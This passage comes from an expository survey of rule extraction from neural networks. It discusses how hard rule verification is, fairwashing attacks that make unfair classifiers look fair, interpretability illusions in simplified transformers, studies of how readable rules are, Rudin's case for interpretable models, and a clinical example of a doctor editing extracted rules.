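2. For each clause, add up the values of its literals and apply cut to the sum.
3. For q clauses, let the output be the sum of the clause values minus (q − 1), or 0 if that is negative.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". For the input (1, 0), which makes A true and B false, both clauses have the value 1 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, so the rule is false. If we add the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B", no assignment satisfies all four clauses, and for every input at least one clause has the value 0. The other three add up to at most 3, so the output is always 0 and the rule holds. A program that could quickly check rules for every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any formula of this kind can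 be true.

Checking rules is also co-NP-complete for networks of on/off neurons with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. But Wurm's proof for propositional rules works with any network, because it puts the difficult formula in the rule's condition and pairs it with a conclusion that can never hold. We can therefore conclude little from it about short rules, whereas the ReLU proof uses a short rule and puts all the difficulty in the network.

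Thrun's method was designed to verify extracted rules, so Wurm is mistaken when he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted this before. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, which Wurm cites, describes Thrun's method as a way of validating rules and lists his 1993 report, *Extracting provably correct rules from artificial neural networks*. Wurm's contribution is to establish how hard verification is for each form of rule.

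### Checking a whole set of rules

Wurm also asks two questions about sets of rules that do not depend on a particular network. A set is consistent if at least one network obeys all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for every input. (This is not the consistency of the FACC criteria.) Two rules can be inconsistent in this sense without contradicting each other on any input:

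*If x is at most 0, the output is 0.*

*If x is above 0, the output is 1.*

If two rules apply to touching regions of the input space but require outputs separated by a gap, no ReLU network can obey both, because its output is continuous. Wurm proves that if the regions are clearly separated and each conclusion can be satisfied, some ReLU network always obeys all the rules.

Deciding whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is in general co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, with consistency defined for ReLU networks. Both problems are therefore at least as hard as checking a rule, and they could be harder, since Wurm does not show that they are in co-NP. The answers are trivial for sets of monotonicity rules, which are always consistent and never exhaustive because every network with a constant output obeys them all.

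Wurm shows that if a ReLU network satisfies a finite, exhaustive set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, its output must be constant. Any other ReLU network has a region where its output slopes. Within a small enough part of that region, each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. One can slightly rearrange the outputs there without introducing new values, and the altered network still satisfies the same rules, so the rules are not exhaustive.

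This limit arises because the rules' conclusions may mention only the output. Aytekin's tree for y = x² avoids the limit because its leaves contain formulas such as 3.47x − 2.83, which relate the output to the input. The argument also applies only to sloping outputs, so it does not rule out a complete set of rules for a network's final choice of class.

### What the hardness results mean in practice

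Checking a rule, like finding the smallest set of rules, has been proven hard only in the worst case. A false rule can be very easy to refute if random testing happens to find a counterexample, but proving a true rule is harder because the proof has to exclude every counterexample.

The difficulty of a proof depends partly on how tightly the rule's conditions limit the inputs. A network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons, each either active or inactive, has about 10¹⁵ combinations of states, far too many to check one at a time. If the rule limits the inputs so tightly that 45 of the neurons can each be in only one state, 2⁵ = 32 combinations remain, and each is a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. A rule that covers half of the input space may leave most of the neurons able to be in either state.

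A network's size is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify rules about it. People often use verification tools to show that tiny changes to one image cannot alter its classification, which is a rule about a very small region. A tool that succeeds at this on a large network may still be unable to prove a general extracted rule about the same network. Readers usually want general rules, and these tend to be the hardest to prove.

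If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method for checking rules can be fast for every network, always correct and always able to reach a decision. Thrun's method never accepts a false rule but leaves some true ones unproved. Trying every combination of active neurons always produces a decision but may take far too long. Restricting the network in advance can avoid the problem. In monotonic graph networks, for example, a few runs are enough to check a rule.

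## What an approximate knowledge base can be trusted for

Few extracted rules come with a proof. Most users have only a fidelity score and a set of rules short enough to read, and they tend to reason as follows:

1. The rules agree with the network.
2. People can read the rules.
3. Anyone who reads the rules therefore knows why the network decides as it does.

Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that rules evolved to match a network make it explainable, and therefore "useful in real-world applications where trustworthiness is paramount". But on unusual cases their rules were sometimes more accurate than the networks, which means the two gave different answers, and the rules cannot explain a network's answer when they disagree with it. Even when they agree, that alone does not show that the rules explain the network's answer.

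### The same answers on different grounds

Suppose that every patient in a hospital's records has either both symptoms A and B or neither. The rules "Y if and only if A" and "Y if and only if B" then have the same fidelity on these records, whichever symptom the network uses. To tell the rules apart, someone has to run the network on an invented patient with only one of the symptoms.

If the rules agreed with the network on every possible input, they would show which inputs determine the answer, but not how the network computes it. Two networks described earlier detect whether the number of active inputs is odd. One counts the active inputs, and the other combines them in pairs. If both have eight inputs, they give the same answer on all 256 patterns, so any set of rules has the same fidelity to both. Rules that describe counting would still be wrong about how the second network works.

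### Fairwashing

If many rule sets match a network about equally well, its owner can choose the one that looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could use this freedom to make an unfair classifier look fair. They measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of two groups, such as men and women, that receive the favourable answer. Their program, LaundryML, modifies CORELS to search for rule lists with a low value of

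(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people on whom the rules and the classifier differ, β sets how much fairness counts, and λ penalises long lists. For each of two datasets, they ran 12 experiments and collected 50 rule lists from each. They then kept the lists with at most half of the classifier's unfairness and picked the most faithful one:

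| Prediction | Fidelity | Unfairness of the classifier | Unfairness of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending within two years | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence also gave a misleading result. It ranked being male second in the income classifier but last in the rules. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, but the method also worked on a neural network trained on the income data.

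The result for reoffending is less worrying, because an auditor could reject rules that disagree with the classifier on a quarter of all people. Explanations of single decisions were easier to manipulate. In the income data, for every rejected woman it was tried on, LaundryML found a rule list that gave her the same answer as the classifier and was completely fair among the people most similar to her.

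Extracted rules can have high fidelity to a network without reproducing its unfairness. Suppose a lender's network approves 210 of 700 men (30%) and 30 of 300 women (10%). A set of rules approves the same people and 60 more women, so it approves 30% of each group. The rules agree with the network on 94% of applicants, but the gap in approval rates is 0.20 for the network and zero for the rules.

The auditor can detect the trick by calculating fidelity separately for each group, since it is 100% for the men and 80% for the women. In general, the unfairness of the rules can differ from that of the network by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. An auditor who can run the network does not need rules to measure its unfairness, because its outputs are enough to calculate the approval rates.

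Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four datasets and four kinds of classifier, including neural networks. They explained the classifiers with rule lists, trees and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The logistic explanations were less than half as unfair as the classifiers, and their fidelity stayed above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card default.

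An explanation tailored to one group of complainants usually worked about as well on other people, contrary to the expectation that it would fail on them and so expose the tailoring. One explanation had 95% fidelity to the neural network it was made for, and it also matched three other kinds of classifier on 93% to 95% of people. An explanation that fits four differently built classifiers this well reveals little about how any one of them works.

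To test the risk better, they suggest finding the lowest and highest unfairness among all explanations above a chosen fidelity. If the range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence of a fair classifier. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, and the attack was also easier on the income data.

### Rules that fail on new data

A faithful description can mislead even when nobody cheats. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified small transformers and compared them with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar data. They did not write out rules, but one of their methods replaces each internal vector with the centre of the nearest cluster, which is often the first step in extracting automata from recurrent networks.

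Friedman and colleagues studied two-layer transformers that had learned to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. They simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends. When they kept only the four main directions in which these numbers vary, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets.

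On new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. With deeper nesting than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did badly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needs for unfamiliar strings.

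A method that keeps whatever varies most in a network's internal activity can discard something the network depends on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) gives a simple example, a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two components of its activity that varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its answers for the hard feature were no better than guessing. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components.

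A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues made another version of the bracket transformer that directed all attention to the single highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an engineer who studied it would overestimate the original.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already occurred in the program. Simplifying one particular attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java programs with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data do not always produce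 one. All these transformers were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying several together might make the differences larger.

### Can people read the rules?

Readability also needs testing, but researchers usually just count rules or conditions instead. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* defines comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in them, and Kodavanti and colleagues use the number of conditions as a stand-in for explainability.

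Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared how well people could use decision trees, ordinary rules, rules with weighted sums, and decision tables. A decision table lists combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry applies to each case. The participants classified a case, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats. But they were all business students who had never used any of these formats, so the result may not hold for experts.

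In another 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of classifiers. The students found trees easier to understand than rules. Because they gave opinions rather than solving problems, this is weaker evidence about what people can do with either format.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions about different trees to 69 people, some new to data analysis and some expert. They recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct and how hard the question seemed. The most important factor was how far down the tree a person had to go to find the answer, which mattered more than the number of leaves. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most cases end after two or three conditions, and the total number of conditions does not capture this.

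The best format may also depend on the reader. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a classifier for loans and for online fraud. One was a formula that multiplies features together, and the others were simpler, including a "directional" rule and point-based forms. With every format, at least 92% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. But finance and risk staff chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and the point-based forms in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and the point-based forms in 72%.

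A rule can be true and still mislead a reader if it contains redundant conditions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) points out that paths in a decision tree can contain any number of them. Suppose Y holds if at least one of A, B and C holds, and a tree tests them in that order. Its last path to Y gives the rule "Y if not A and not B and C". The rule is true, but C alone is enough, and a reader might think that the absence of A and B contributed to the decision. With 20 atoms, the longest path to Y has 19 redundant conditions.

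People can also predict a system well without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI system's decisions and then predicted further decisions. Of the 23 in one condition who got at least 80% right, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong rule and two saw no pattern. In another condition, 17 participants stated the rule correctly, but nine of them got less than 80% right. The numbers are small and short written answers are hard to score, but the results suggest that a test of prediction alone can overestimate how well people understand a system.

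### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS, argued in 2018 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions, such as parole, and use interpretable systems from the start. She reasoned that an explanation matching the network perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and a person affected by the decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

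She also warns that an explanation may use different features from the system it explains. For example, a system might predict reoffending from age and criminal history without using race. If these features are correlated with race, an explanation based on race can match the system's predictions fairly well and wrongly suggest that the system uses race, which is the reverse of fairwashing.

An interpretable system avoids these problems because its rules make the decisions rather than approximate another model's. Rudin argues that such systems often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful features. On the Florida reoffending data, the CORELS algorithm found three short rules, using age, sex and prior offences, that were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that courts use.

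One reply to Rudin is that the network may be more accurate. Kodavanti and colleagues write that rules evolved directly on the data have difficulty matching networks, but the evidence is mixed. C4.5 did about as well as Towell and Shavlik's network on splice junctions but much worse than Craven and Shavlik's on heart disease. A hospital should therefore try an interpretable system on its own data before assuming it would lose accuracy. Rudin's case is harder to make for images and text, where single pixels or letters mean little.

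Another reply is that the network may already be in use, and the person asking for an explanation may be unable to replace it. As Aïvodji and colleagues note, building a transparent system requires the cooperation of whoever trains and runs it. A regulator or a rejected applicant may have only the network's answers. Even a willing owner may no longer have the training data, which is one reason Kodavanti and colleagues extracted rules without that data. This reply justifies using extracted rules as evidence about the network, but it does not make them more faithful.

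Sometimes researchers want to understand the network itself. They can't learn how GPT-2 represents web addresses, for example, by training a decision tree on the same text. Rudin's argument is about high-stakes decisions, so it does not apply to such research.

The first half of her dilemma also overlooks that an exact translation can be useful without replacing the network. Chang and colleagues converted controllers into exact trees to speed up proofs, but suggested that the networks still be used for control. A system made of rules also has to be readable, because a long tree with redundant conditions can confuse its users even when the tree itself makes the decisions.

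### A doctor edits the rules

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, describe a case in which a medical professional read and changed extracted rules. Their convolutional network is trained to detect pleural effusion, an abnormal build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The extraction method, ERIC, treats each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer as "on" when its activity is above its average for the training images, then grows a decision tree over these on/off values.

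To give the filters meanings, Ngan and colleagues trained a second network to locate nine regions of the chest, such as the outline of the heart, and checked which region each filter usually responded to. The first rules used five filters. Two of them responded to the right collarbone and one to no particular region. The medical professional saw no meaningful connection between these three and effusion. The edited rules instead used filters for the left and right hilar regions, where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. In a further version, Ngan and colleagues swapped the filter for the heart's outline for another one that responds to the same region:

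| Rules | Fidelity | Effusions detected | Healthy images recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 98.2% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| After the review | 97.0% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| With another heart filter | 96.8% | 92.0% | 97.0% |

The network itself detected 95.0% of effusions and recognized 97.5% of healthy images. These percentages apparently refer to the 400 training images, since most of them would not give a whole number of images out of the 80 used for validation. If so, the three rule sets differ in fidelity by at most six images, far too few to show which filters the network relies on.

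Ngan and colleagues also obtained better evidence by switching off filters in the network itself. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.3% with only the filters that they could link to a region, 19% of the total, and to 93.0% with only the other 81%. Either group is almost enough alone, so the network may well use both. Deleting a meaningless filter from the rules does not stop the network from using it, so the edited rules may be a worse account of how the network reaches its outputs than the original ones.

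The edited rules can serve as a classifier or as a plan for changing the network. When Ngan and colleagues left on only the filters for the four regions in the edited rules, the network's accuracy was 92.0%, about four percentage points lower than before. The altered network at least depends on regions that the reviewer considered relevant. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) go further and put user-edited knowledge back into a network.

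The choice of filters depends largely on one person's judgement of what is plausible. Effusion typically appears in the lower part of the lungs, yet the edited rules still use a region in the upper chest. The study also did not test whether doctors make better diagnoses with the edited rules.

### How much fidelity each use needs

Rules used for debugging can have low fidelity, because an engineer can check anything suspicious by running the network. A wrong rule only wastes some time. For example, Weiss and colleagues failed to extract an automaton from the email network, but their attempt still exposed a string that the network wrongly accepts. But the rules need to reproduce the network's mistakes, and Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules rarely did.

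An audit needs high fidelity within every group. If the rules match the network on at least 99% of the men and 99% of the women, their unfairness is within 0.02 of the network's. An overall fidelity of 99% doesn't guarantee this, because the rules could still disagree with the network on half the members of a group that makes up 2% of applicants. Averages are also not enough for a single disputed decision. The auditor should change the features that the rule mentions, run the network again and check whether its output changes as the rule predicts.

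Measured fidelity is rarely enough for safety assurance. If n random tests show no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests with no disagreement, and the result applies only to inputs like those tested. Where one exception could injure someone, the rules should be sound, at least for the inputs where people rely on them. They need not cover every input if people can treat the uncovered cases as unsafe, as with Thrun's robot arm.

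A scientist looking for hypotheses can accept low fidelity, because experiments will test whether the hypothesis is true. For example, a biologist can test in the laboratory whether three of five particular letters are enough for a binding site, even if that rule describes the network poorly. Fidelity matters more if the scientist wants to know what the network found that simpler methods missed, because even a close imitation of the network can leave that out, as Eshbaugh found.
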